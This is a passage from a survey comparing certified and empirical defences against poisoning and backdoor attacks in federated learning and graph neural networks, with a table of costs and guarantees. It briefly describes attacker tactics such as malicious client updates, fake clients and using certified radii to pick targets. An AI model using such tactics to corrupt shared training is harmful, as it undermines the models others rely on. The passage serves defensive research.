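The four attacks are also weak, and none was designed for private training. Clipping reduces the effect of the scaled updates, and the optimised updates came from attackers who did not know how the server combines them. On graphs, adaptive attacks removed 40% of the apparent robustness, and similar attacks on private training might lower the 83.9% considerably. Measuring how much each cause contributes to the 62 points would require a better attack or a better proof.

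Even the lower end of the range is optimistic. With only 100 models, allowing for sampling error at 99% confidence would shift each average by 15 percentage points, and no prediction would then be certified against three users. The 21.9% must therefore have been calculated as if the averages were exact.

The gap is smaller for some other guarantees. Xie and colleagues also bounded the attacker's average success, and the measured results came close to that bound when there were few attackers and they poisoned all of their data. Exact certificates, such as LabelCert for flipped labels on graphs, leave no gap for the infinitely wide network they describe. Low certified accuracy is therefore not always the result of a loose proof.

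### What each kind of defence costs and covers

The table compares the main approaches. The accuracies come from different datasets and models, so they show the size of the loss within each row but can't be used to rank the rows.

| Approach | Accuracy without an attack | Cost | Certified budget | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust aggregation of updates | Almost no loss in some tests, 11 points lower for Bulyan in another | One training run | None | Malicious updates look unusual; FLTrust needs clean data |
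| Voting among client groups (FLCert) | Lower than a single model | Similar training per client, but up to 500 models per prediction | 10% of clients for 81% of MNIST images | Fixed client IDs and repeatable training |
| Private training | Up to 3 points lower after pooling 100 models | 100 to 1,000 training runs | A few malicious users | The server clips updates and adds noise honestly |
| Noise on the global model (CRFL) | Nearly half lost at the noise that stopped a backdoor | One training run and 1,000 noisy copies | Small triggers in one attacked round | Convex loss and limits on what malicious clients do |
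| Filtering edges or robust message passing | Varies with the defence | Usually one training run | None | Attacked edges differ from ordinary ones |
| Dividing a test graph's edges (GNNCert) | At most 3% lower on six of eight datasets | 30 passes per graph | Up to 15 changed edges | The attacker did not influence training |

Almost all of the extra computation in private training comes from repeating the training, since clipping and noise increased the time per round on a dataset of tweets only from 6.06 to 6.11 seconds. FLCert can avoid extra training because a model for a small group of clients needs fewer rounds. On MNIST with uneven data, a group's model converged in fewer than 100 rounds, compared with about 1,000 for a single global model. With the same amount of training per client as for the single model, FLCert had a certified accuracy of 73% against 100 malicious clients out of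 1,000, one percentage point less than with longer training.

A certificate holds against any attack within the budget, so the defender does not have to predict the next attack or trust that someone has searched thoroughly for one. Many empirical defences have failed against attackers who knew about them, so this is a substantial advantage, especially for a model that will stay in use for years.

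Each proof covers only small attack budgets and fixed kinds of attack. If an attacker can register fake phones at almost no cost, a certificate against 100 of them may offer little protection. The same certificate is more useful when each client is a hospital or bank whose identity the server can check. Certificates can also help an attacker. Researchers have used certified radii to choose which predictions to attack, since a small radius suggests an easy target.

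Empirical defences are not limited to a fixed attack budget, and some add almost no overhead. They can be useful even if an adaptive attack exists. Mujkanovic and colleagues gave their attackers perfect knowledge of the model, the data and the defence, and acknowledge that a real attacker is unlikely to have all of this. A filter that stops common attacks may be enough where occasional failures are tolerable. But the defender cannot tell from past tests how the filter will perform against somebody who has studied it.

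A defender can also combine certified and empirical defences. FLCert works with any training algorithm, so each group can use a robust aggregation rule. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the median and trimmed mean gave about the same certified accuracy as plain averaging. Krum gave less because it uses only one client's update in each round. FLTrust gave the most when few clients were malicious, because the server's clean data helped small groups to learn.

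Private training is harder to combine with rules such as Krum. Xie and colleagues argue that the certificate still holds when the server adds other defences, because processing a private result cannot make it less private. Their argument covers only defences applied after the noise is added. If the server applies Krum to the clipped updates first, one malicious client can change which update Krum selects and move the result by up to twice the clipping length. With 40 clients per round, that is 40 times as far as it could move the average, and the server would need correspondingly more noise for the same guarantee.
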